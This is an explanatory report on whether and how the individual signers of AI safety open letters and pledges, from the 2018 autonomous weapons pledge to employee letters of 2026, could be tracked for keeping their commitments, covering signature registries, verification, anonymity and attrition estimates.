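# Public trackers and registries for monitoring individual AI safety commitments

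## What it means to track a personal commitment

An individual AI safety commitment is a public promise that one person makes about their own part in developing AI, such as refusing certain work or taking a precaution before releasing a system. Tracking the commitment means checking later, with the person or in the public record, whether they kept it. AI researchers have signed many open letters and a few personal promises, but hardly anyone has checked what the signers did next. Political scientists, charities and bodies that monitor governments have more practice at tracking commitments, and a tracker of AI commitments can use most of their concepts.

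### A call on others and a personal pledge

Much of what AI researchers sign contains no promise. A call on others is a signed statement that asks governments or companies to act but promises nothing about the signer's own conduct. An invented example is "Governments should require independent testing of powerful AI models before release." A personal pledge is a signed promise about what the signer will or will not do, such as "Until the end of 2029 I will not help to train a model that no independent body will test."

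Both sentences express the same worry, and one person could sign both on the same day. But the philosopher John Searle held that the point of a promise is that the speaker takes on an obligation to do something, and someone who signs the invented call takes on no such obligation. If she then accepts a job training untested models, a critic may call her inconsistent but can't accuse her of breaking a promise.

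Titles and labels are a poor guide to whether a text commits its signers to anything. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 campaign fronted by online video creators, links to its signature form with the words "Skip to the pledge", but the text calls for a global slowdown through international agreements and does not commit signers to any action of their own. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, does not commit its signers to anything either.

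Some texts fall between advice and commitment. In June, a working group made up largely of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), with separate recommendations for individual mathematicians, institutions, policymakers and AI companies. Several of those for individuals come close to pledges, such as adding a section to their papers that discloses the software they used and withdrawing from harmful work if necessary. But these are written as instructions, without dates, and a signer could fairly say that she endorsed good advice without promising to follow it. If she leaves the disclosure section out of her next paper, a tracker can't determine whether she broke a promise, because the wording leaves unclear whether she made one.

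### Recording, verifying and tracking

Registering signatures, verifying them and tracking commitments are separate jobs that people often confuse. A signature registry records who signed, when, and under what affiliation. Verification means checking that a signature comes from the person named. Tracking means repeatedly checking whether signers have done what they promised and publishing the results. An organiser can do the first two jobs perfectly without knowing whether anyone has kept their commitment.

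The word "verified" beside a name probably causes some of the confusion between checking a signature and tracking a commitment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts several of the best-known AI letters, uses it for signatures where its staff have been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has made a public declaration online. Every signature it publishes also goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and review by a vetting team. These checks protect the letter against fake signatures but don't cover what signers do afterwards.

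The Leiden Declaration's registry, which listed 4,445 signatories in autumn 2026, is an example of careful recording and verification. According to the declaration's *Privacy notice* (2026), a signer either logs in through ORCID, a service that gives each researcher a permanent identifying number, or confirms an email address at a recognised academic domain by clicking a link that expires after 20 minutes. The registry stores the time of consent and the version of the terms then in force. An email signer's badge shows only the domain of the address, because organisers do not treat a confirmed address as proof of the job title or affiliation the signer enters. Names stay public indefinitely unless signers withdraw, which they can do without asking an organiser.

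Withdrawal blanks the public entry and deletes the stored link to the person's ORCID number or email. This is considerate towards signers, but later readers of the list cannot tell a person who withdrew from one who never signed. Anyone studying withdrawals by name would need their own dated copies of the list. The notice describes no procedure for checking whether signers follow the recommendations.

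Organisers of AI letters usually do not track what signers do after signing. This is reasonable when a letter calls on others to act, because the signers have promised no conduct that anyone could check. A signature may not even be good evidence of what the signer believes. *Why They're Worried*, a 2023 survey, asked early signers of the letter calling for a pause in AI training why they had signed, and reports that not all of them agreed with every line.

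### What makes a pledge checkable

A stranger can check a pledge that has a named act, a start and end date, stated exceptions, and public evidence of the act. Missing dates or exceptions lead to disputes over particular cases, while a pledge without a named act or public evidence can't be checked at all.

Others who track promises also begin by filtering out those too vague to assess. The Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments publish plans for becoming more transparent and accountable, employs reviewers to check what became of those plans. Under its *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025), reviewers first decide whether a commitment's aims and actions are clear enough, and its activities objectively verifiable enough, to assess. If not, they class it as "not reviewable" and assess it no further. Political scientists apply a similar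 test to campaign promises. Thomson (2016), in *The fulfillment of parties' election pledges*, compared 12 countries and counted only commitments detailed enough for researchers to test after the election.

The promise "I will not publish in journal X" names an act that the public can check, because a journal prints its authors' names. But it has no dates or exceptions, and both matter in practice. A paper submitted before the signing may come out a year after it, a co-author may insist on the journal, or the signer may need to publish a correction to an old article there. A trackable version might read, "From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 I will not publish in journal X, except for papers already under review today." A promise not to *submit* would be much harder to check, because a rejected submission normally leaves no public trace.

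A promise not to publish in a named outlet is about as checkable as a researcher's promise gets. Academics who boycotted the publisher Elsevier made promises of roughly this sort. One article in the outlet is enough to show a breach, but a tracker by itself can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because signers who kept it may never have published there anyway.

The promise "I will develop AI responsibly" fails on all four counts. One engineer could publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so that outsiders can inspect it, and another could withhold them to prevent misuse. Both could claim to be keeping the promise, and no record could contradict either of them. To make it checkable, the signer would have to narrow it considerably, to something like "For every model whose release I lead in 2027 or 2028, I will publish an independent safety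 test by the day of release." Companies also make vague promises. Six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and one of the complaints Nautilus collected in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* was that the accord didn't define key terms such as "alignment" or propose a way to measure them.

*Narrow but underdetermined*, a critique of research on election pledges, argues that several studies define pledges too narrowly by counting only clear commitments whose fulfilment someone can verify. The same objection applies to tracking individuals. A signer who publishes every safety test but ignores the results would get full marks on a narrow promise about testing while doing badly on a broad one about responsibility, which was presumably the one that mattered to her. It seems better for a tracker to list vague pledges and label them uncheckable than to leave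 them out, since readers can then see how much of what people promised the score doesn't cover.

### Who supplies the evidence

In self-report, the signer supplies evidence of her own compliance, for example on a yearly form. In an outside audit, someone else judges her compliance from public records, without her help. Only the signer knows whether she turned down a job offer, so a promise about job offers needs self-report, but a signer who took the job has a reason to give a misleading answer or leave the form blank. An auditor can cover everybody, including people who never reply, but sees only acts that leave a public trace, and may attribute a paper to the wrong person with the same name.

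The reviewers at the Open Government Partnership combine the two. They look first in the country's public repository, then try the responsible official at least twice, using at least two means of communication. If they still find nothing, they record both the gap and their efforts in the report. Their completion scale has a grade called "No Evidence Available", separate from "Not Started", so that a missing answer is not reported as a failure to act. National officials and the other members of the country's forum then get 21 days to comment on the draft before a further period of public comment. A tracker of individuals could copy nearly all of this, and the chance to correct a draft matters even more when the subject is a named person. But a government in the partnership has an official contact and must keep a public repository, while a researcher who signed a web form three years ago has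 neither and may have changed jobs and email addresses since.

Signers who do not answer are the largest practical difficulty, because they affect attrition, the figure most readers will look for. Attrition is the fall over time in the share of signers known to be keeping a pledge. Suppose 1,000 people sign, and three years later 400 answer a survey, with 360 saying they have kept their promise and 40 admitting they have not. A headline could report that 90% kept it, which is true of those who replied. Of all 1,000 signers, 36% are known to be keeping the pledge. If all 600 silent signers were also keeping it, the true share would be 96%.

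With *N* signers, *K* known to have kept the pledge and *U* unknown, the true share lies between *K*/*N* and (*K* + *U*)/*N*, if the replies are honest. The range narrows only if someone finds out whether the signers who didn't reply kept the pledge. If an auditor searched public records and found breaches by 90 of the 600, the upper limit would drop from 96% to 87%. The lower limit would stay at 36% unless the auditor also counted a clean public record as a kept promise. That would be fair for the journal pledge, because a breach would be public, but not for the promise about job offers.

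The invented survey's attrition of 64 percentage points does not necessarily mean that close to 64% of signers broke their promise. Some will have broken it and some will have withdrawn openly, but others will have retired, died or missed the email. A useful tracker would report these groups separately where possible.

One way to reduce the number of signers whose current position is unknown is re-affirmation, which means asking signers at set intervals to renew, amend or withdraw their pledge. Much depends on what happens to those who ignore the request. Most public lists keep a name until its owner removes it, so silence counts as continued support. *Commit* (2024) describes a group-chat application that does the opposite. Members see the discussion only after they promise to take part, and the promise lapses, by default after a few days, unless they renew it. The paper claims that many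 groups gain far more than they lose when less committed members drop out. A chat group can measure that gain in messages, but organizers who want a pledge list to look large have a reason to keep names from lapsing.

Re-affirmation also requires a way to reach signers. Organisers of the Leiden Declaration delete an email signer's full address from the signature record seven days after they approve or reject the signature, and keep only a coded fingerprint that nobody can turn back into an address. This protects signers well, but it leaves the organisers without a mailing list if they want to ask whether people still stand by the text.

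### What tracking might do to signers

Tracking might strengthen a promise because people are more likely to do what they said they would when someone keeps a record and others can see it. But a public record also shows broken promises, so tracking might have a chilling effect, in which people decline to sign or speak because they fear the consequences of being listed.

Promises can influence behavior even when nobody monitors them. In a field experiment with students at a German cafeteria, *Promises on the go* found that 63% of those who had promised to return at least half of a €4 sum did so, though they faced no foreseeable consequences for breaking the promise. In a comparison group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% returned some. It would therefore be wrong to credit a tracker with every promise its signers keep.

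In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, Harkin, Webb and Chang (2016) pooled 138 randomised studies with 19,951 participants. Prompting people to monitor their progress improved their goal attainment by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, a modest gain, and the effect was larger when they reported the outcomes or made them public. But the participants were monitoring their own goals, so we can only guess whether the result holds for a researcher whose conduct a stranger is checking.

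The evidence on deterrence is thinner and mixed. The University of Michigan's *Committing to exercise* describes a 12-week trial in which researchers gave 165 people with obesity a pedometer and a weekly choice of whether to set a step goal. Participants set a goal in 88% of weeks when their goals stayed private, 78% when the system posted their goals to Facebook, and 77% when it also posted their results. Daily steps rose in every group, with no statistically significant difference between groups.

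Almost all of the drop came from publishing the goal rather than the outcome. If the same held for AI pledges, where the names are usually public already, a tracker would put off few additional people. It may well not hold, because missing a step goal is only a little embarrassing among friends, while an employer may be reading a list of AI researchers. *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* found the reverse effect in another field experiment, where making the choice public led more people to agree to forfeit money if they failed to follow through. Its explanation is that people commit partly to signal something to others, which suggests that the audience for a list matters at least as much as whether it is public.

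## AI open letters from 2018 to 2025 and why their signers were not followed

Between 2018 and 2025, AI researchers and their supporters signed five widely reported texts about the dangers of AI. The pause letter of March 2023, the extinction statement of May 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025 call on others to act. The other two, a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and a 2024 set of commitments on protein design, contain personal pledges. Searches for each text by name in October 2026 turned up no tracker of its individual signers. Searches can miss unpublished work, but a public tracker should be fairly easy to find.

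Most AI open letters contain no promise to track. That is probably not the only reason their signers were not followed, because apparently nobody followed the signers of the two pledges either.

### Three calls on others

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. None of the letter's 31,810 signers promised anything about their own work.

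A few signers ran AI labs themselves. Fortune (2023) named Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture among the early signers. They made no written offer to pause if everyone else did, though their signatures could be read as one because the letter was addressed to "all AI labs". The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call concerned only the very few developers able to train such large models.

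Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people added false names to the list of signers, some of them maliciously. The institute then tightened its verification process and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It keeps the list public and gives an email address for correcting signatures, but has announced no plan to ask signers whether they still agree.

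The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk followed in May 2023. It says that reducing this risk should be a global priority but not who should do what, which leaves a tracker even less to monitor than the pause letter does. The center took more care at the start to verify signers. It required them to confirm a work email address, and made the confirmation message more noticeable after some overlooked it. Staff still had to assess submissions from addresses that might not belong to the person named.

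The center also published only the names of sufficiently notable signers, reasoning that such a list would carry more authority. That makes sense for a statement meant to persuade, but the public list is therefore incomplete, and an outsider could not use it to work out what share of all signers took any action. The work addresses would also be a poor way to contact signers later, because people lose them when they change jobs.

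The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. It has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. Signers again made no commitments about their own conduct.

The statement's website carries the privacy policy of OpenLetter.net, a signing service run by Survival and Flourishing .Com. The company's *Privacy Policy* (2023) predates the statement by almost two years and covers every letter on the service. The service stores each signer's name, email domain and links to any connected social media accounts, and shows them publicly beside the person's signature on every letter they sign. It may also let users rate how notable other signers are and whether they are who they claim to be, and may use the ratings to decide which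 signatures to display.

The company sets no date for deleting this information. It keeps the data until it decides they are no longer needed and no law requires keeping them longer. Depending on where they live, signers may be able to have their data deleted, but the company warns that it can't delete what it needs to provide the service. It may also hand over information in response to a subpoena.

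OpenLetter.net is in some ways a better starting point for a tracker than the Leiden Declaration's registry, whose organisers soon delete the full addresses of people who sign by email. OpenLetter.net reserves the right to send signers updates about open letters, so an organiser could probably write to them years later and ask whether they still stand by the text. An outsider could use the linked accounts to tell apart two people with the same name. The same features make the service less comfortable for signers, who may not expect that a stranger could find everything they have signed there. The policy doesn't mention checking what signers do.

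### Two texts in which signers bound themselves

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* asks governments for laws against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Because those laws did not exist, its signers also promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The institute announced the pledge at a large AI conference in Stockholm in July 2018, with signatures from 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations. The count has since reached 5,218.

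An auditor would need to know which weapons the pledge covers. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), the Future of Life Institute's press release, defined them as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. The definition excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. These exceptions are useful, but they appear in the press release rather than in the pledge, so a signer could deny having agreed to them.

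The pledge has no end date, and "support" is vague. A signer who designs a targeting system for a lethal autonomous weapon has clearly broken it. It is much less clear whether a signer breaks it by publishing image recognition research that an arms manufacturer later uses, or by working on search engines at a company with a defence division. Evidence is also often unavailable, because governments and contractors keep much weapons work secret.

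The second text came out of an AI safety summit held in October 2023 by the Institute for Protein Design, a research centre at the University of Washington. Protein designers use AI to invent proteins that do not exist in nature, for medicines, vaccines and new materials. They worried that someone could use the same tools to design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous. In *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), senior researchers in the field agreed to ten voluntary commitments and suggested ways to carry out each one.

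In the third and most concrete commitment, the signers promised to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that can show they follow the industry's standard screening practices. A lab that wants to make a designed protein normally orders the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. Some suppliers compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping. The signers reasoned that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the DNA order is a good place to catch a dangerous one.

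The signers were few enough for one person to follow. At the launch in March 2024, UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported more than 100 senior scientists from more than 20 countries and noted that signing did not imply endorsement by their institutions. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signers. By April 2025 the list gave the names, institutions and countries of 186 signers, including David Baker and Frances Arnold, both Nobel laureates in chemistry.

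The organisers kept a separate list of supporters, people who endorsed the text without taking on the commitments. This is a good idea that other registries could copy, as the case of the AI researcher Yann LeCun shows. At the launch, he wrote "Signed" in a social media post that DailyAI reproduced, but the April 2025 list names him as a supporter. A tracker based on his post would have listed him as making ten promises that, according to the registry, he had not made.

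### Which of the protein-design promises an outsider could check

To check the DNA commitment, an auditor would have to find out where a signer's lab buys its DNA, and then whether that supplier screens orders properly.

Purchase records are private, but biologists often name their suppliers in the methods sections of their papers. An auditor could read each signer's papers since March 2024, note the suppliers and check whether they belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. This would miss labs that don't name their suppliers and purchases that didn't lead to a publication.

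The second step is hard because consortium membership shows only that a supplier has agreed to screen, not that it does. The head of one DNA company, writing in The Scientist, described the industry's arrangement as "largely an honor system". A signer could buy only from reputable suppliers and still not know whether they had screened her orders, and anyone running a tracker would know even less.

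If the check found no breaches, it would be hard to tell how much of that was due to the pledge. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI and biosecurity* that the White House had already issued a directive to stop recipients of federal research money from buying from suppliers that don't screen. An American signer with a federal grant might have bought from the same companies without the pledge.

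The other commitments vary in how easily they can be checked. An auditor could check the promise to communicate the risks of research by reading the papers that accompany new software. The promise to review the field's risks at "regular, secure meetings" is hard to check because the meetings are closed, and the promise to report concerning practices usually leaves no public trace. The promise to do research for the benefit of society cannot be checked, and neither can the promise to develop AI responsibly.

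An auditor might need a lot of judgement to assess the fifth commitment, which is to look for safety risks in protein-design software and mitigate them. The developers of Evo, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, as a precaution against misuse. They then published the model's weights, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a harmless family, and the episode is not evidence of whether the developers kept a promise, since the release came at about the same time as the commitments. But if signers did the same today, one auditor could count the missing data as mitigation, and another could object that the signers should have foreseen how easily others would put it back.

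All ten commitments also carry the qualification that each signer should enact them in ways "appropriate for them". A signer accused of falling short could always answer that the suggested measure wasn't appropriate for her. This defense is weak for the DNA commitment, because the word "only" leaves little room for interpretation, but it would probably be sufficient for most of the others.

### The follow-up that did happen

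Organisers and journalists returned to the pause letter, but they mostly looked at companies and governments. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (September 2023) listed questions for AI companies and made policy recommendations. It also printed new statements from eight prominent signers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, wrote that he was at least as concerned as before.

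These eight statements are the closest thing to a reaffirmation that any of the five texts produced. They still fall short of one, because the institute chose whom to quote and had reason to leave out signers who had changed their minds. The eight also didn't describe what they themselves had done since signing.

Aguirre, the institute's executive director, published a second review, *The Pause Letter* (2024), on the letter's first anniversary. He reported that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He also reported that governments had begun to act. The United States had issued an executive order on AI, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. This was a fair test of the letter because it was addressed to companies and governments.

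Journalists took much the same approach six months after the pause letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning a longer battle over public opinion. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) listed advances in AI since the letter. Neither article covered what the signers had done since then.

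*Why They're Worried*, the only study of the signers themselves, examined why they signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at the time of the letter, gathered the views of 37 signers through interviews and questionnaires, and summarised the study in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. All 37 thought companies were developing and deploying advanced AI in an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous way. Yet many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and their main worry was often something other than human extinction, such as misinformation or job losses.

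Many signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause had other goals. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down despite competition. Others hoped to get regulators to act sooner, or to correct a public picture of AI that they thought swung between extreme optimism and extreme pessimism. A tracker that scored signers on whether they had campaigned for the pause would have marked many of them as failures for not pursuing a goal they never had.

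The study is limited as evidence about signers in general. Its 37 participants were experts, they account for about one in 860 of the signatures the institute now counts, and nothing indicates that the students chose them at random. Struckman and Kupiec also put the number of signers at over 50,000, well above the institute's figure, possibly because they included signatures the institute had not yet vetted. Still, the study found that many signers didn't want a pause, and only a very unusual sample would make that finding irrelevant.

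Searches found a check on only one signer of the 2018 weapons pledge, Elon Musk, and only because the searches included his name. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported in February 2026 that his companies SpaceX and xAI had entered a contest to build swarms of drones that obey spoken commands. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, compared this with Musk's signature and concluded that he had reversed his position.

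That may well be right, but a careful auditor would need to settle several questions before recording a breach. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Musk signed as an individual, though the pledge would mean little if it let him build through a company what he had promised not to build himself. It is harder to determine whether the drones would count as lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder, contestants must write software that turns voice commands into instructions for the swarm, and later phases include finding and attacking targets. The system would meet the institute's definition if the drones chose whom to attack within an area the operator named, but not if an operator approved each target. Under a completion scale like the Open Government Partnership's, an auditor in February might have marked the case something like "No Evidence Available" and returned to it when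 the contest ended.

News coverage of Musk's old promises is also not a tracker, since it covers only one famous signer. Journalists had much less reason to look up the promises of a robotics lecturer who signed on the same day. The searches for this report did not cover the other signers one by one, so somebody may have written about a few of them.

The searches found no check on whether any signer of the protein-design commitments had kept them. The same community held a workshop in January 2025 that built on the commitments and produced *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which recommends better DNA screening, weighing the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular contact between scientists and policymakers. Its summary does not mention whether signers had done what they promised ten months earlier.

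### Explanations that fail for the two pledges

Three of the letters called on others to act. Their signers made no promises, which almost fully explains why no one tracked them. That explanation fails for the weapons pledge and the protein-design commitments, whose signers made promises about their own conduct.

Vague wording is a better explanation for the lack of tracking, but still an insufficient one. It makes most of the ten protein-design commitments hard to score, and it would make many cases under the weapons pledge impossible to settle. But it doesn't explain why the clear parts also seem to have gone unchecked. Nobody seems to have gone through the methods sections of 186 scientists' papers to see where they buy DNA, or to have asked the signers of the weapons pledge whether they had worked on weapons.

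Differences in what signers meant also matter less for a pledge than for an open letter, because other people are entitled to rely on the words of a promise. Struckman and Kupiec's findings suggest that a signature on the pause letter expressed a general worry, and it would be wrong for a tracker to record it as more. With a pledge, the wording still counts even if the signer misunderstood it, just as someone who signs a lease thinking it allows pets still has to deal with the clause that forbids them.

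The explanation has some force for the weapons pledge, because the Future of Life Institute invites people to sign it with the words "To express your support, please add your name below". The pause letter's form uses nearly the same wording, so a visitor could sign the pledge, which is a lifelong promise, thinking that she was endorsing a cause. The organisers of the protein-design commitments avoided this problem by giving supporters a separate list.

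Signers never agreed to be tracked, which is a good reason for organisers to be careful. The weapons pledge form did not warn signers that anyone might contact them later or examine their careers. But lack of consent is mainly an objection to some methods of tracking, such as publishing answers to a private survey. It is a weaker objection to comparing papers that signers chose to publish with promises that they also chose to publish, just as Tangermann did not need Musk's permission to write about him.

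The protein designers partly agreed to a review. They promised to "continuously reevaluate" how the community implements its commitments. This probably means a general discussion among colleagues rather than a published score for each person, so it is hardly consent to a tracker. Still, a signer could hardly claim that she had never expected anyone to ask about her commitments.

### Explanations that survive

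Nobody was responsible for following up on either pledge, though cost was not necessarily the obstacle. The Future of Life Institute describes itself as having more than 35 full-time staff, and it paid people to vet signatures, write reviews and produce policy papers. If an auditor needed two hours to search each signer's public record, checking the 186 protein designers would take about nine weeks of full-time work. Checking all 5,218 signatures on the weapons pledge would take close to six years, but a random sample of 300 would take about 15 weeks and give a reasonable estimate for the whole list.

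The protein designers had an even easier way to follow up with signers. In late 2024 Rosetta Commons, a network of labs that develop software for protein design, surveyed its community about biosecurity, first in person at a conference in Copenhagen and then online. Rosetta Commons (2025) used the answers in a comment to the US government on the safety of AI models for chemistry and biology. Not every member had signed the commitments, but many people belonged to both groups. Adding a question about DNA suppliers for those who had signed would have taken almost no effort. The answers would only have been self-reported, but no one has even that information now.

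No one asked signers whether they had kept their promises, probably because organisers had little reason to. Organisers gain from a long list, and the Future of Life Institute displays the number of signatures near the top of each letter. A report that 5% of signers had broken their promise would have brought the organisers bad press, while a report that everyone had kept it would have interested few people. The institute has been quick to point out when AI companies fall short, but it was journalists who publicly compared Musk's conduct with his pledge.

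This explanation is plausible but rests on guesses about motives. No public record shows that an organiser considered a tracker and decided against it, and the idea may not have occurred to them. It also can't be the whole explanation, because both lists of names are public and any outsider could have tracked the signers. Researchers have scored AI companies on their voluntary commitments without the companies asking them to. Individual signers get less of this attention, presumably because one researcher's conduct usually matters less than a company's and because naming private people is riskier for the critic.

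Organisers also saw law, rather than individual conscience, as the real goal. Signers of the weapons pledge promised to hold themselves to a high standard because there were no international rules, so their promise was a stopgap. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had signed the protein-design text as supporters, argued similarly that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises alone to protect people in medical experiments or to contain live Ebola virus, and shouldn't do so for the most dangerous biological models. People who hold this view will tend to work on legislation rather than check whether their colleagues keep their promises.

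The problem with this reasoning is that a stopgap can last a long time. In September 2026, eight years after the weapons pledge, the Future of Life Institute was still reporting on governments that wanted treaty negotiations to begin. The longer it takes to make the law, the more it matters whether signers have kept their word.

Much of the evidence about whether signers kept their commitments is also hidden, which the usual explanations leave out. Work that would break the weapons pledge is often secret, so a signer with a clean public record may still have broken it. A tracker of that pledge would find a few conspicuous breaches and have to class nearly everyone else as unknown, which discourages people from starting one. This is less of a problem for commitments about DNA purchases, which scientists often disclose.

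Finally, the weapons pledge and the protein-design commitments have no end date or review date, so journalists, funders and the signers themselves have had no set day to check whether either had been kept. The pause letter, by contrast, named a six-month period, and when it ended, the institute, Axios and Gizmodo all checked what had happened.

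## Employee letters of 2026 and the trade between anonymity and follow-up

AI company employees take a risk when they sign a letter about AI, because their employers can read the list of names. Organisers of employee letters have therefore let people sign anonymously. But nobody can ask an anonymous signer two years later whether she still agrees, unless the organisers have kept a way to reach her.

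### Thirteen employees in 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was an early case. Its 13 signers were current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind by the count in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks of their companies' work. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, not to punish staff who went public after other processes had failed, and to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Anyone who collects anonymous signatures must likewise confirm that each signer is an employee without exposing the signer's identity.

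Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and the only named signer who listed a current job at an AI company worked at Google DeepMind. The signers explained that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

The seven names allow a limited follow-up. At least two of them also appear on the list for "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, though one has an added middle initial there, so that match is only probable. The overlap suggests that these people were still worried two years later and still willing to say so. The six anonymous signers can't be traced this way, and they may have signed later letters or changed their minds.

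The gap matters a little more here than for most calls for others to act, because the signers also accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should take their concerns there first. An auditor who thought a company had met that condition could check whether any named signers had gone straight to the press instead, but she could not check the six unnamed signers.

### How Google and OpenAI staff signed in February 2026

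The letter of February 2026, "We Will Not Be Divided", grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted wider military use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that staff at the two competitors sided with Anthropic and asked their companies' leaders to keep refusing the same two uses.

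The letter's title is worded as a promise. According to *"우리는 분열하지 않는다" 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026), a report in the South Korean daily Dong-A Ilbo, the signers also declared that they would stand together against the department's pressure. But neither the title nor the declaration names a specific act, so a signer who stayed at OpenAI after it signed a contract with the department around that time had broken no promise.

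The letter's website described how signing worked. Employees proved that they worked at Google or OpenAI with their work email address or a document, which one organiser reviewed. The organisers deleted the names and email addresses of anonymous signers within 24 hours of verifying them. They also kept a public log of errors, which listed one false signature and two people entered twice. About half of the first 450 or so signers were anonymous.

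This design suited the organisers' aim. In a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted, the signers argued that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only if staff did not know where their counterparts stood. Staff can learn this from a count of verified employees, so it matters much more that every anonymous signer works at one of the companies than that anyone learns their names.

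Deletion also protects signers better than a promise of confidentiality, because nobody can leak, steal or subpoena a record that no longer exists. By contrast, OpenLetter.net, the service behind the superintelligence statement, may hand over its data if subpoenaed. Some exposure probably remains even after deletion, because a confirmation message sent to a work address passes through the employer's mail system, where the organisers can't delete it. A signer worried about this would do better to prove her employment with a document.

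### What deletion rules out

Organisers who have deleted a signer's name and address cannot ask her to renew, amend or withdraw her signature. If she changes her mind and contacts them, they have no record to confirm that one of the anonymous entries is hers, so the most they could do is take her word for it and lower the count by one.

Anonymity also makes errors harder to find. If an employee signs anonymously twice, the organisers can't detect the duplicate unless they keep a coded fingerprint of each address, as the organisers of the Leiden Declaration do. The error log was a good idea that few other registries have tried. The log is short, but that is weak evidence that the list had few errors, because mistakes are much harder to notice among anonymous signers than among named ones. Outsiders can't repeat the checks and have to trust one reviewer's judgement.

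A tracker cannot tell from published totals alone why two counts differ. The Dong-A Ilbo reported 957 signers on 4 March, and six days later Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900. It seems most likely that Fortune used an older figure, but the organisers could also have removed bad entries, or people could have withdrawn.

Deletion also limits how precise any later survey could be, because each signer whose view is unknown widens the range in which the true share who still agree may lie. If half the signers can't be reached, that range is at least 50 percentage points wide. Even if every named signer replied and still agreed, an organiser could say only that the true share was between 50% and 100%. For the 13 signers of the 2024 letter, the range would be at least 46 points wide if nobody could reach the six anonymous ones.

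Anonymity does not prevent all follow-up. Organisers could have given each anonymous signer a secret code when she signed and asked her to return with it a year later to reaffirm her support. They would learn that the same verified employee still agreed without holding her name again. But the code would not help an auditor check whether she had kept a promise about her work, because the auditor would need to know whose work to examine.

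### "Pacing the Frontier" and its growing list

*Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that this could push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

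The letter had 1,134 signers on the day it launched, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A GitHub user copied the whole list that day and posted it as plain text, which made a breakdown possible. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signers in this copy, so 24% were anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 signatures, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. The total reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

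The share of anonymous signers was therefore about half the share among the February letter's early signers. Signing in July was probably less dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, while the February signers were asking their own bosses to defy the government. The July organisers also seem to have focused on recruiting senior people, who may have less to fear. Two letters are too few to show which of these mattered more. Even so, 267 people kept their names off a statement that, in most cases, their employer endorsed.

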